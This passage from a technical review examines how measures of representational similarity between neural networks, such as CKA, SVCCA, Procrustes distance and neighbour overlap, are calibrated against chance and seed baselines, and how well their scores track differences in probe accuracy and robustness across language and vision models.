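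The follow-up by Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2022), *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations*, traced the blocks to a small group of "dominant" images, whose values on the first principal component could be orders of magnitude larger than the median. The dominant images had blue backgrounds in one network and white backgrounds in another with the same architecture but a different seed. Plain blue images strongly activated the first network but not the second, and plain white images did the reverse.

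The researchers then removed the most dominant 10 per cent of images from the comparison, without changing the networks. The block disappeared in all three training runs, and in one of them removing 1 per cent was enough. They also prevented blocks by penalising a layer during training if its first principal component explained more than 20 per cent of the variance. The penalty made representations more similar across seeds without reducing accuracy. A low CKA between two networks with blocks may therefore largely reflect a difference in which background colour produces large activations, and good performance doesn't depend on that difference.

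Two image networks can have similar maps of CKA between their own layers, each with a large block, even though the representations in those blocks differ. *Logic Before Language* (2026) reports that such maps for a language model correlated above 0.99 across seeds, but this correlation alone doesn't show that the representations match.

### Matching layers in large language models

In *Inference-Time Decomposition of Activations (ITDA)*, Leask, Nanda and Al Moubayed (2025) repeated the layer-matching test on five copies each of GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers, and GPT-2 Medium. Guessing would find the matching layer about 8 per cent of the time in GPT-2 small and 4 per cent in GPT-2 Medium.

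| Measure | GPT-2 small | GPT-2 Medium |
|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 16% | 7% |
| SVCCA | 50% | 44% |
| Linear CKA | 69% | 61% |
| Relative representations | 87% | 78% |
| ITDA | 88% | 89% |

Relative representations describe each input by its cosine similarity to a fixed set of other inputs. ITDA builds a dictionary of activations for each layer, adding an activation whenever the existing entries can't reconstruct it well. Its similarity score is the share of entries that two layers' dictionaries have in common, matching entries by their text and position.

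Linear CKA chose the wrong layer in fewer than one in a hundred cases on the convolutional networks, but in about four of ten on GPT-2 Medium. Given Garcia's substitutions, some of these errors may be matches with a neighbouring layer that does nearly the same thing. ITDA is better at finding the exact layer, but the differences it detects between neighbours may not matter for the output.

When models have different numbers of layers, researchers usually match layers by relative depth. In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) trained linear maps from each layer of a Qwen model to each layer of a deeper, independently trained one. The maps fitted best between layers at the same relative depth. The researchers concluded that the deeper model spreads the same kind of computation over more layers, so layer 20 of 40 would correspond to layer 10 of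 20.

In *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures*, Wolfram and Schein (2025) found the same pattern with neighbour overlap in 24 language models, using 2,048 texts from the web. For every pair of models, overlap was higher on average between layers at similar relative depths than between other layers. But when they compared models with 80 and 32 layers, only the early layers matched almost one to one. Many middle layers of the larger model matched a few in the smaller one, and the late layers all resembled one another. *Semantic Convergence* (2025) used SVCCA to compare features extracted from two Gemma models and found the best match between layer 14 of 26 and layer 19 of 42, which are 54 and 45 per cent of the way through.

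These studies have no independent record of which layers correspond. Their findings about the models therefore depend on the similarity measure being sound and do not test it.

The match also depends on the inputs. When Wolfram and Schein replaced the web texts with random strings of characters, similarity no longer followed relative depth. Early and late layers tended to group strings by their last few characters, so they agreed with one another across models, while middle layers did not. High agreement at the right depth can also have a trivial cause. *Five Architectures, One Shared Space Cross-Model Representational Alignment Without Weight Merging* (2026) reports agreement of 0.90 and 0.93 among five language models at the embedding layer. At that layer the model has only looked up the words, and the paper attributes the agreement to shared vocabulary. Agreement fell to between 0.33 and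 0.45 in the middle of the models and rose to about 0.65 at the end.

A few very large activations can distort scores in language models, much as dominant images do in image networks. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) found that the middle layers of untrained models scored as more alike than those of trained models on both CKA and Procrustes distance. For one pair of models, CKA was about 0.01 when trained and 0.8 when untrained. The paper attributes this to a few units with unusually large activations, which affect the trained models more.

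### What passing the test certifies

A similarity measure could match layers across seeds without containing any information about what they compute. For example, it could compare only the average size of each layer's activations. Csordás and colleagues found that the activations carried forward by skip connections in Llama 3.1 70B grow rapidly with depth. If copies of such a model trained from different seeds had the same growth curve, this measure would match their layers almost perfectly.

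A measure that passes the test therefore detects some property that changes with depth and recurs across seeds, but that property may not matter for function. The original test could not check whether it does, because all ten networks had the same architecture and learned the same task, and none was known to work differently from the others.

A failure to match layers is informative when the layers are known to differ. CCA's 1.4 per cent accuracy on convolutional networks reflects a real weakness, because those layers differ greatly in width and content. If the mismatch is between two interchangeable neighbouring layers, or inside a block that differs with every seed, the ground truth may be wrong instead.

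## What score do unrelated networks get?

The layer-matching test only requires knowing which of several scores is highest. Interpreting a single score, such as a CKA of 0.6 between two language models, takes reference points, and researchers commonly use two.

The first baseline is the null distribution from shuffled inputs. Shuffling leaves the geometry within each network unchanged, so any similarity that remains comes from the measure and the shape of the data. Comparing a score with this baseline tests whether the two networks respond to the same inputs in related ways at all.

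The second, the seed baseline, shows whether two networks differ more than retrained copies of one network do. If the chance level is 0.5 and the seed baseline is 0.95, a CKA of 0.6 means that the networks have little in common. If the chance level is 0.01 and the seed baseline is 0.62, the same CKA means that they are almost as alike as retrained copies.

### Why wide layers look alike

Suppose every unit in two networks produces independent Gaussian noise. If a layer has many more units than there are inputs, the activation vectors of any two inputs are nearly at right angles. Linear CKA compares the networks using a table of similarities between inputs for each one. Both tables have large entries on the diagonal, where each input is compared with itself, and small entries elsewhere. Shuffling the inputs in one table keeps the diagonal entries on the diagonal, so the tables overlap strongly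 however the inputs are paired.

Shi and colleagues, in *From Plato to Aristotle*, give a formula for the average CKA over all shuffles of n inputs. It uses the participation ratio P of each representation, which is roughly the number of directions that share the variance:

P = (sum of the variances)² / (sum of the squared variances)

average shuffled CKA = √(P_X × P_Y) / (n − 1)

For d units of Gaussian noise and n inputs, P is about nd/(n + d), so the chance score is about d/(n + d). With 1,024 inputs, the chance score is about 0.5 for 1,024 units and 0.8 for 4,096 units. The formula also explains the chance CKA of 0.976 mentioned earlier, since 8,192/(200 + 8,192) is 0.976.

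Trained layers can have a much lower chance score than their width suggests, because a few directions often account for most of the variance. Representation A in the earlier example has 21 directions but a participation ratio of only 1.4. Two such representations of 1,024 inputs would have an average CKA of about 0.001 when shuffled.

Width also inflates the scores of related networks. Gröger and colleagues prove this for Gaussian features that share part of their signal. With a fixed number of inputs, CKA approaches 1 as the layers get wider, even if its value on unlimited data would be 0.25.

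They also measured how other similarity measures score unrelated noise:

| Measure | Score for unrelated noise |
|---|---|
| Linear CKA | Rises with width |
| Procrustes similarity | Rises with width |
| CCA, mean correlation | Peaks when the numbers of units and inputs are about equal |
| PWCCA | Approaches its maximum once there are more units than inputs |
| SVCCA | Hardly depends on width |
| RSA with rank correlation | Stays near 0 |
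| Neighbour overlap | k/(n − 1) at any width |

The chance score for neighbour overlap doesn't depend on network width, because each network's k neighbours are in effect a random draw from the other inputs. With k = 10 and 1,024 inputs, it is 10/1,023.

Debiased CKA corrects the width effect by leaving out each input's comparison with itself and adjusting the remaining sums. Its average over shuffles is exactly 0, and its standard deviation for n inputs is √(2/(n(n − 3))), which is 0.0014 for 1,024 inputs and 0.037 for 40. In simulations by Gröger and colleagues, it agreed closely with a correction based on shuffling.

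### Taking the best of many layer pairs

Researchers often don't know which layers of two models correspond, so they score every pair of layers and report the highest score. This raises the score expected by chance, because the highest of many chance scores is above their average. Two models with two layers each have 4 pairs of layers, and two models with 128 layers each have 16,384. If the scores were independent and normally distributed, the expected maximum would be about one standard deviation above the average for 4 pairs and about four standard deviations above it for 16,384.

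Neighbouring layers of real models have similar scores, so the effect is smaller than this, but deeper models still have more chances of a high score. Gröger and colleagues confirmed the inflation in synthetic models made of noise. Correcting each pair of layers separately and then taking the maximum did not remove it.

Their calibration method therefore applies the whole procedure, including the choice of the maximum, to shuffled data:

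1. Score every pair of layers and record the highest score, T.
2. Shuffle the inputs of one model, using the same shuffle for all of its layers. Score every pair again and record the new maximum.
3. Repeat this for 200 to 500 shuffles.
4. Sort T and the shuffled maxima together, and take the value 95 per cent of the way up the list as the threshold c.
5. Report (T − c)/(1 − c), or 0 if T is below c.

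For example, a CKA of 0.85 with a threshold of 0.80 becomes 0.25, while a neighbour overlap of 0.16 with a threshold of 0.02 falls only to 0.14. Identical representations still score 1.

All layers need the same shuffle because the layers of a model resemble one another. Shuffling them separately would destroy that resemblance. Each shuffled comparison would then have more independent chances of a high score than the real comparison had.

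Shuffling freely also assumes that the inputs have no order or grouping. *The Platonic Brain* (2026), which compares models of electrical brain recordings, uses a stricter baseline for inputs that follow one another in time. It slides one sequence of recording windows along the other and moves the windows that fall off the end to the front. This keeps neighbouring moments together, so two models don't beat the baseline merely because their representations both change slowly.

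### Do large models still converge?

Gröger and colleagues applied their method to the evidence that models represent the world more similarly as they get larger. They compared 12 language models with 17 vision models (204 pairs) on 1,024 images and their captions. For each measure, they correlated the similarity score with the language model's capability, before and after calibration.

| Measure | Before | After |
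|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Debiased CKA | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Procrustes similarity (48 pairs) | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Neighbour overlap, k = 10 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Neighbour overlap, k = 100 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

After calibration, the models still converge on which inputs are neighbours, a pattern named the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis. They do not seem to agree on the distances to those neighbours, since calibrated CKA with a narrow Gaussian kernel, which depends mostly on nearby inputs, showed no alignment. Linear CKA still showed a trend, with a correlation of 0.45, though calibration weakened it.

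Shi and colleagues argue that the calibration itself can remove a trend. The threshold for the maximum is close to the highest chance level of any pair of layers, and that pair may not be the one with the highest real score. Suppose a small model's best pair has a CKA of 0.50 and its threshold is 0.20, giving a calibrated score of 0.38. A larger model's best pair has a CKA of 0.60, but another of its layers has many effective dimensions and raises the threshold to 0.45, so its calibrated score is only 0.27. If the researchers had chosen the larger model's best pair in advance, and that pair had a chance level of 0.20, the calibrated score would have been 0.50.

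They tested this explanation on four families of language models. The table shows the rank correlation between a language model's size and its highest CKA with a vision model, averaged over the 17 vision models.

| Family | Parameters | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.56 to 7.1 billion | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 7 to 30 billion | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 3 to 13 billion | 0.88 | 0.18 |
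| Pythia | 0.07 to 6.9 billion | 0.93 | 0.89 |

The trend remained only in Pythia, where the raw score grew faster than the highest chance level. When the researchers instead compared only middle layers or only last layers, the trend in calibrated CKA kept its sign in all four families. Calibration hardly affected the trend in neighbour overlap, because its chance level is the same for every pair of layers.

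This criticism applies to comparing calibrated scores between models whose thresholds come from different layers. It doesn't invalidate using the threshold to test whether the best pair of layers beats chance.

The results at fixed layers do not establish global convergence either. Shi and colleagues had only three sizes of LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA, too few for a statistically significant trend within either family. The trends also depended on how they prepared the activations. With the preprocessing used in the original convergence study, which limits extreme activations, the BLOOMZ trends at the middle layer were 0.70 for CKA and 0.84 for neighbour overlap after they subtracted the average shuffled score. When they only scaled each activation vector to length 1, the trends became −1.00 and −0.92.

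The two studies also report different results for debiased CKA. Its chance level is 0 for every pair of layers, so the mechanism that Shi and colleagues describe should not affect it. Its trends changed by at most 0.06 in their four model families, but Gröger and colleagues found that calibration reduced its correlation with capability from 0.65 to −0.01. These figures are not directly comparable, because Gröger and colleagues pooled all the model families, whereas Shi and colleagues measured the trend within each one. But the discrepancy means that uneven chance levels across layers may not fully explain the lost trend. It remains unclear whether overall geometry converges.

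### Neighbour overlap on larger sets of inputs

Neighbour overlap remains after calibration, but it depends heavily on how many inputs researchers compare. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke and colleagues compared the vision model DINOv2 with an OpenLLaMA language model. The overlap of ten nearest neighbours was 0.135 when they were drawn from 1,024 inputs, but 0.008 when they were drawn from 15 million. The overlap stayed stable when the number of neighbours was set to one per cent of the inputs.

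The falling chance level does not explain this decline, because chance adds less than 0.01 to the score at 1,024 inputs. At 15 million inputs, chance is 10 in 15 million, so an overlap of 0.008 is about 12,000 times chance, even though the models share less than 1 per cent of their neighbours.

With few inputs, a photo of a car might have the same nearest neighbour in both models simply because no other input is closer. In a larger pool, its nearest neighbour may be a car in the same pose in the vision model, but a caption about the same make in the language model. Koepke and colleagues conclude that the models share broad categories but organise the details differently. They apply this to the Aristotelian hypothesis too, arguing that ten neighbours out of 1,024 inputs is a coarse neighbourhood, so what Gröger and colleagues call local agreement may be agreement about categories.

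Shi and colleagues attribute at least part of the collapse to the change of scale. As the pool grows, the tenth-nearest neighbour moves closer, so smaller differences between the models are enough to push inputs in or out of the neighbourhood. They measured overlap on sets of 256 to 16,384 images. Chance overlap halves each time the set doubles. For vision–language pairs, the median fell from 0.091 to 0.0085, or by about a third per doubling. It fell by about 14 per cent per doubling for pairs of vision models, and by less than 1 per cent for copies of a Pythia model trained from different seeds.

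These explanations are largely compatible. A larger pool makes the test stricter, so scores from pools of different sizes are comparable only if k is the same share of the inputs. But it doesn't lower every score equally. Koepke and colleagues found that pairs of models trained on the same type of data still had an overlap of 0.35 to 0.62 in the large pools, so the sharp drop in scores between vision and language models reflects a real difference in fine structure.

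### Which kinds of agreement imply others?

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You et al.) rejects the contrast between local and global agreement because neighbour overlap ignores distances while CKA uses them, so the two measures differ in more than scale. It proposes a global measure that also ignores distances, based on the minimum spanning tree, which connects all n inputs with the n − 1 links of smallest total length. The score is the share of links that two networks' trees have in common.

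After calibration, spanning-tree overlap rose with model size much as neighbour overlap did. The two measures had a rank correlation of 0.968 across the 204 pairs. You et al. then gave each shared neighbour or link less weight the more its distance differed between the networks. At one setting, a 10 per cent difference reduced the weight to 0.39, and neighbour overlap fell to 39 per cent of its original value and spanning-tree overlap to 35 per cent. At a setting ten times stricter, the same difference reduced the weight almost to 0, and both scores fell to about 6 per cent of their original values.

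Spanning trees may not provide much evidence of global agreement. Shi and colleagues prove that a spanning tree always contains the link from each input to its nearest neighbour. In their 136 vision–language pairs, these links made up about 88 per cent of those the two trees shared. Spanning-tree overlap is therefore mostly neighbour overlap with k = 1, which helps explain the correlation of 0.968. The remaining links, which join separate clusters of neighbours, agreed more often than expected by chance in nearly all pairs, but the researchers could not establish that this agreement grows with model size.

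Shi and colleagues organise the dispute by the strength of the criteria. One criterion is stronger than another if every pair of networks that meets it also meets the other. For exact agreement, part of the order is

same distances, up to overall scale → same order of all distances → same ranking of inputs around each input → same k nearest neighbours

If two networks rank all distances in the same order, they also have the same spanning tree. But they can share nearest neighbours without sharing a spanning tree, and vice versa. A CKA of 1 is among the strongest conditions because it requires the same distances up to scale, while neighbour overlap is among the weaker ones. The original hypothesis describes models that agree on all distances, but its main evidence is neighbour overlap.

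This order strictly holds only when agreement is exact. A CKA just below 1 guarantees little about neighbours. In the earlier example, representations A and B have a CKA of 0.999, but B lacks twenty of A's directions, and those directions may determine which inputs are closest.

Vision and language models also differ in how they order distances. Shi and colleagues fitted the distances in one model to those in the other. After a straight-line fit, allowing any increasing curve, which can stretch distances but not reorder them, explained at most about another 0.1 per cent of the discrepancy. Most of the remaining difference was therefore in the order of the distances.

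### Errors from few inputs or units

Shuffling corrects the zero point of a measure, but a score can still be wrong if the chosen inputs happen to be unrepresentative. Neuroscience experiments have a second source of error because they record only a small sample of the neurons in a brain area.

Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2026), in *Centered Kernel Distance*, study both sources together. They trace the upward bias in the terms that make up CKA to comparisons of inputs with themselves and of units with themselves. The usual debiased CKA removes only the input self-comparisons. They also prove that no estimator of CKA or squared Procrustes distance can be unbiased when both inputs and units are samples. Corrections can reduce the bias but often add random variation.

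They therefore analyse a related distance, which averages the squared difference between the two centred tables of similarities without CKA's normalisation. This distance does have an unbiased estimator. For n inputs and samples of d_X and d_Y units, its variance satisfies

variance ≤ C × (D × e + e²), with e = 1/n + 1/d_X + 1/d_Y

where D is the true squared distance and C depends on how extreme the activations can be. The rate does not depend on the number of dimensions of the input space, so comparing responses to natural images need not require an astronomical number of images.

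It does show whether more neurons or more images would help more. With 50 neurons from each of two brain areas and 1,000 images, e is 0.041. Using 10,000 images lowers it only to 0.0401, but recording 500 neurons from each area with the original 1,000 images lowers it to 0.005. In an artificial network, researchers can usually record every unit, so the choice of inputs is the main source of sampling error.

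The bound gives a rate rather than an error bar, because Xiong and colleagues did not try to make the constant tight. For a particular experiment, they recommend the bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the inputs and units and recomputes the score to see how much it varies. The bootstrap is unreliable when the true distance is near zero, and a shuffling test works better there.

In *Statistical inference on representational geometries*, Schütt and colleagues developed a bootstrap for RSA that resamples both the inputs and the people or animals in an experiment. They found that the obvious version counts measurement noise three times and so overstates the uncertainty, and they derived a correction. If the inputs aren't resampled, the error bars apply only to the images in the experiment and can't be used to tell whether a ranking of models would hold for other images.

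### What beating a shuffle rules out

A score above the null distribution is weak evidence of similarity, because any shared response to the inputs is enough to produce one. Suppose two image networks both respond strongly to brightness but have nothing else in common. Bright images will be close together in both networks, and shuffling will destroy that agreement, so with enough images the real score will be significantly above the shuffled ones.

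All 204 vision–language pairs in the study by Gröger and colleagues scored above the shuffled baseline at the 5 per cent level, on both global and local measures. Most had a p-value of about 0.002, the smallest possible with 500 shuffles. Significance could not distinguish strongly aligned pairs from weakly aligned ones, so the dispute depended on the size of the scores. In one of the study's simulations, unrelated random networks given the same inputs had a calibrated CKA of 0, but the inputs were Gaussian noise, which presumably has no dominant property, such as brightness, for both networks to pick up. Some researchers try to subtract the similarity of the inputs, which shuffling cannot do.

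A high score also does not confirm any particular correspondence between two networks. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) examines proposed maps from one language model's activations to another's. Adding a random rotation to a map can ruin it without changing the CKA between the models. In tests on Pythia models, a criterion based on descriptive similarity wrongly accepted 12 of 20 null cases. A second test altered an activation in one model, used the map to transfer the change to the other model, and compared the effects on the two models' outputs. It rejected every null case and accepted the genuine map in all four configurations.

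### How alike does retraining make two networks?

The seed baseline is a much more demanding reference point, and related comparisons can serve a similar purpose. Koepke and colleagues compared vision–language pairs with pairs of vision models on the same images. RSA was about 0.95 between vision models of the same family and 0.82 between two different families. Vision–language pairs reached 83 to 92 per cent of the vision models' level on CKA, but only 51 to 58 per cent on RSA. The gap looks smaller on CKA because CKA mostly reflects the few strongest directions, where vision and language models agree best. Neuroscientists similarly use a noise ceiling, an estimate of the best score any model could reach given the noise in the recordings and the differences between subjects.

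The similarity of retrained networks is not a fixed property of an architecture. Umar and Laio (2026), in *Signal-to-Noise Ratio and Sample Size Govern Representational Alignment in Neural Networks*, trained identical networks on separate samples of noisy data. This is a looser baseline than changing the seed alone, because the training examples differ as well. For a simple linear network, they derived the correlation between the directions that two copies learn. If α is the number of training examples divided by the number of input dimensions, and S is the ratio of signal to noise, then

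correlation = S / (S + 1/(α − 1)) when α is above 1

correlation = αS / (S + 1/(1 − α)) when α is below 1

With equal amounts of signal and noise, the correlation is 0.17 at α = 0.5, falls to 0 at α = 1, and rises to 0.5 at α = 2 and 0.91 at α = 11. It is lowest at α = 1 because the network there has just enough freedom to fit its training data exactly, including the noise, so each copy learns its own noise.

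Nonlinear networks trained on real images showed the same dip. Less noise always made the copies more alike, but more data sometimes made them less alike, and copies that performed better on new data were not always more alike. A seed baseline from a network trained on plentiful, clean data may therefore be too high for judging networks trained on scarce or noisy data. The baseline copies need the same amount and quality of training data as the networks being compared.

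## Do scores follow differences in probe accuracy and robustness?

Chance levels and seed baselines help interpret a score, but they don't show whether a change in the score goes with a change in what a network can do. Ding and colleagues tested this for linear CKA, PWCCA and Procrustes distance. They began with two simple experiments on the language model BERT, then built benchmarks that measure how closely each distance follows differences in function.

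### Two experiments on BERT

The experiments used copies of BERT base, which has 12 layers of 768 units, pretrained from different seeds. One experiment tested specificity. These copies make very similar predictions on familiar data, so a good measure should give a small distance between layer 7 of one copy and layer 7 of another. The researchers averaged the distances over five pairs of copies.

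Under PWCCA, layer 7 was further from the other copy's layer 7 than from any other layer of its own network. A new seed therefore appeared to change the representation more than several layers of processing did. CKA gave a better result, with layer 7 closer to the other copy's layer 7 than to layers 4 and 10 of its own network. Under Procrustes distance, two layers of one network had to be four or five layers apart before they differed more than the same layer did between seeds.

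The other experiment tested sensitivity. Ding and colleagues deleted principal components from a layer, starting with the smallest, and trained a probe to tell whether a sentence was positive or negative. They recorded how many components they had to delete before the distance from the original exceeded the measure's seed baseline. In the last layer, the probe was 80 per cent accurate before any deletion, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

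| Measure | Components deleted at the threshold | Probe accuracy at the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| PWCCA | about 55% | 75% |
| Procrustes distance | about 85% | 70% |
| CKA | 97% | 63% |

CKA distance did not exceed its baseline until only about 23 of the 768 components were left. By then, the probe had lost 17 points of its 30-point lead over guessing. Deleting the smallest components first is a hard test for CKA because it gives most of its weight to the largest ones. PWCCA did worst on specificity but best on sensitivity, and Procrustes distance came between the other two in both experiments.

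### From intuition to a rank correlation

These experiments assume that changing the seed is harmless and that a large deletion is harmful. To avoid these assumptions, Ding and colleagues used the rank correlation from the earlier four-network example. They took the most accurate representation in each set as the reference, then correlated the other representations' distances from it with how far their accuracy fell below it.

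No representation is more accurate than the reference, so sorting by the accuracy gap sorts them from most to least accurate. The procedure therefore tests whether less accurate representations lie further from the best one. If a new seed lowers accuracy, a measure scores better when it gives a larger distance, so the procedure doesn't assume that changing the seed is harmless.

The table gives Spearman's rho for each benchmark. Where a benchmark covers several layers, the researchers ran the procedure at each layer and averaged the results.

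| What varies | Representations | Accuracy measured on | Procrustes | CKA | PWCCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT: seed and layer | 120 | Probe: does a sentence answer a question? | 0.862 | 0.876 | 0.763 |
| BERT: seed and layer | 120 | Probe: sentiment | 0.890 | 0.905 | 0.829 |
| BERT: seed and deleted components | 140 at each of 5 layers | Probe: sentiment | 0.860 | 0.751 | 0.870 |
| BERT: fine-tuning seed | 100 at each of 12 layers | HANS | 0.551 | 0.462 | 0.568 |
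| Smaller BERT: pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | 100 at each of 8 layers | Antonyms | 0.243 | 0.227 | 0.204 |
| Smaller BERT: pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | 100 at each of 8 layers | Numerical reasoning | 0.071 | 0.122 | 0.031 |
| **Average for language** | | | 0.580 | 0.557 | 0.544 |
| Image network: seed and layer | 70 | Probe: CIFAR-100 | 0.485 | 0.507 | – |
| Image network: seed and layer | 70 | Probe: house numbers | 0.363 | 0.372 | – |
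| Image network: seed | 100 at each of 14 layers | Corrupted CIFAR-10 images | 0.060 | 0.057 | – |

The researchers could not compute PWCCA for the image networks, because they had fewer images than units.

Correlations are highest in the benchmarks that vary the layer or delete components, both of which change probe accuracy a great deal. In the layer benchmarks, depth probably accounts for much of the agreement. Probe accuracy and distance from the best layer both change with depth, so a measure that depended only on the number of layers between two representations might also do well. The benchmarks that compare networks at the same layer avoid this problem, and their correlations are much lower.

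### Robustness to unfamiliar data

HANS is a harder test of this kind. Its 100 networks were fine-tuned from one pretrained BERT, with different seeds, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They performed similarly on ordinary examples, but their accuracy ranged from 0 to nearly 60 per cent on HANS pairs such as "The lawyer thanked the judge" and "The judge thanked the lawyer". The two sentences share all their words but neither follows from the other, so a network that relies on shared words gets such pairs wrong.

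All three distances correlated with HANS accuracy, even though Ding and colleagues computed the representations on ordinary sentence pairs rather than on HANS. Some of the variation between seeds, which the specificity experiment treated as noise, therefore reflects a real difference in behaviour.

The results vary widely between layers, which is not visible in the averages. Ding and colleagues report that CKA was slightly ahead at layer 7, with a rho of 0.658 against 0.647 for both Procrustes distance and PWCCA. At layer 12, CKA's rho fell to 0.192, while Procrustes distance had 0.465 and PWCCA 0.574. When the researchers resampled the 100 networks 2,000 times, Procrustes distance and PWCCA were significantly ahead of CKA in layers 8 to 12. In the first seven layers, the 95 per cent intervals for the differences in rho all included zero.

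The remaining benchmarks were meant as a challenge for future measures. The researchers tested 100 smaller BERT models, one for each combination of ten pretraining seeds and ten fine-tuning seeds, on unusual examples involving antonyms or numbers. They also tested 100 image networks on images with 19 kinds of corruption, such as blur, fog and noise. These networks' accuracy on normal images had a standard deviation of only 0.2 points. No measure had an average rho above 0.25 on any of these tests. For Procrustes distance, rho ranged from −0.225 for altered contrast to 0.171 for one kind of noise.

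Ding and colleagues suggest two reasons for the low correlations on the language tests. Accuracy varied less than on HANS, which leaves smaller differences for a measure to detect, and it may be harder to account for pretraining and fine-tuning seeds together. If either explanation is right, a measure can follow large differences in robustness but miss moderate ones.

### How strong is the case for Procrustes distance?

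Ding and colleagues recommend Procrustes distance for its consistency. It came first on only one of the six language tests, the one with antonyms, and second on the other five. Its average of 0.580 is 0.023 higher than CKA's, mostly because of the benchmark with deleted components. Without that benchmark, the averages would be 0.523 for Procrustes and 0.518 for CKA.

On the image results, neither CKA nor Procrustes distance is clearly better. CKA has a slightly higher Spearman's rho on both probes, but Procrustes distance has a slightly higher Kendall's tau. The image averages are 0.307 for CKA and 0.303 for Procrustes distance. The paper's summary table lists 0.041 for CKA on corrupted images, but its detailed results give 0.057, which would raise CKA's average to 0.312. Procrustes distance is thus a safe choice when a researcher doesn't know which kind of difference matters, but these results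 don't show that it is the best measure for any particular kind.

Many of the examples in the benchmarks are also not independent. Of the 30,480 examples, 26,600 reuse the same 1,400 representations for 19 kinds of corruption. The 120 representations in each BERT layer benchmark come from only ten networks. Ding and colleagues therefore warn that the usual p-values are invalid wherever representations share a seed, and they tested the differences between measures only on HANS, where each network had its own fine-tuning seed.

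### One reference and one number

Each benchmark measures every distance from the same reference network, so an unusual reference could affect the whole result. The resampling on HANS partly guards against this, because each resample used its own most accurate network as the reference, and the best of 100 networks is missing from about 37 per cent of resamples.

The ReSi benchmark instead correlates scores with accuracy differences over all pairs of networks, as *From Layers to Networks* (2026) describes. The result doesn't depend on a single reference network, but it includes comparisons between weaker networks, which using an accurate reference was meant to avoid.

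Even with an accurate reference, the accuracy gap doesn't show which inputs each network gets right. If two networks each answer 80 of 100 questions correctly and none of their mistakes overlap, they differ on 40 questions but have the same accuracy. The test then penalizes a similarity measure that correctly places them far apart.

A single probe also tests only one use of a representation, whereas Harvey and colleagues showed that CKA and CCA average over many. Ding and colleagues therefore look for a measure that correlates well across many tasks. They reject the simpler option of defining similarity as the difference in accuracy on a few probes, because so few can miss important differences.

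### No correlation among eight vision models

Shkolnikov (2026) ran a similar comparison on large pretrained vision models. The models' weights stayed fixed, and linear probes used their activations to predict how far each of five fingers was bent in photographs of hands. Shkolnikov scored each probe by R², the share of the variance in the angles that it predicts, then took the layer with the best probe from each of eight models and computed linear CKA for all 28 pairs.

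The rank correlation between CKA and the difference in R² was 0.03 (p = 0.88). If models with higher CKA had more similar probe performance, the correlation would have been clearly negative. DINOv2 and DINOv3, two generations of a model trained on images without labels, had the highest CKA (0.881). Their R² differed by 0.033, more than the 0.008 difference between SigLIP 2 and CLIP, which both learned from images with text and had the lowest CKA (0.412).

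This result is better evidence against a strong relationship than against a moderate one. Each model appears in seven pairs, so the pairs are not independent, and Shkolnikov estimates that the test could easily have missed a correlation of 0.3 or 0.4. The models also performed similarly, with R² between 0.479 and 0.559. Five were statistically equivalent, so the order of the ten performance gaps between them is probably mostly noise. Applying Ding and colleagues' procedure to the published scores, with SigLIP 2 as the reference, gives a rho of 0.07, but from only seven comparisons.

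The result may arise because the probe needs very little of the representation. It predicts five numbers from about a thousand units, and many arrangements of those units can support equally good predictions. The differences between models also depend on the task. DINOv3 was ahead of DINOv2 by 0.033 on hands, 0.075 on head position and 0.21 on gaze direction. A CKA score computed on hand images can't indicate which of these gaps to expect.

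*Information Routing in Atomistic Foundation Models* (2026) reports a similar case among four models of crystals. At the final layer, one transformer had a CKA below 0.4 with each of the other models, even though probes could read geometric information similarly well. The paper gives no correlation, so this is only an example of low CKA despite similar probe performance.

### A relationship that runs one way

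A correlation near zero can hide a relationship that holds in only one direction. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (Almudévar and Ortega, 2026) proves that if two representations contain the same information about the input, they are equally useful for every task that depends only on the input. The reverse is false, because two representations can support the same task while keeping different information that the task doesn't need.

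They tested this on 12,459 pairs of layers from 58 image networks. Their similarity score was the share of one layer's variance that a simple map could reconstruct from the other layer, calculated in both directions and taking the lower value. They counted two layers as functionally similar if each could replace the other, through a small trained map, while the network kept more than 95 per cent of its original accuracy. The probability of functional similarity approached 1 as the similarity score approached 1, but many pairs with low scores were also functionally similar.

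If this pattern holds more widely, a set of networks with middling scores could show little correlation between similarity and accuracy gaps, even though a score close to 1 would be informative. Most of Shkolnikov's pairs are in that middle range, with a CKA between 0.4 and 0.8.

The guarantee doesn't directly apply to CKA. In the earlier example, B keeps one of A's 21 directions and has a CKA of 0.999 with A, but a linear map can reconstruct only 83 per cent of A's variance from B. Almudévar and Ortega found that CKA closely followed a version of their score (R² = 0.937), but only in simple fully connected networks, and they did not test transformers.

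The theory also helps explain why the choice of task matters. If two representations are equally useful for distinguishing 100 classes, they are also equally useful for distinguishing 20 groups of those classes, but the reverse is not necessarily true. In the experiments, the same pairs of layers were almost always at least as interchangeable on the 20 groups as on the 100 classes. Probing with a harder task should therefore reveal differences that an easier one misses.

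### The choice of data can decide the result

In *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets*, Ciernik and colleagues (2024) compared 64 vision models on 23 image datasets. For each dataset, they correlated CKA with the difference in classification accuracy across all pairs of models.

The correlation was strongly negative on most single-subject datasets, such as flowers or pets, so models with similar representations also had similar accuracy there. It was consistently weak on specialised images such as medical scans. The negative correlation was weakest on ImageNet-1k, the standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, where many pairs of accurate models had dissimilar representations.

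Ciernik and colleagues suggest that networks have more ways to classify varied photographs correctly. A network can recognise a boat by its shape or by the water around it, but telling two flowers apart may depend on a few details. They did not test this explanation directly, and some of the models had been trained on ImageNet, which may also have affected the result.

Shkolnikov found no correlation on photographs of hands, which also cover a single subject. The difference may be due to the models, since 64 varied models probably differ more in accuracy than eight strong ones, and a wider range makes a correlation easier to detect. The result of testing a similarity measure on one set of images may therefore depend as much on the images and the range of models as on the measure.

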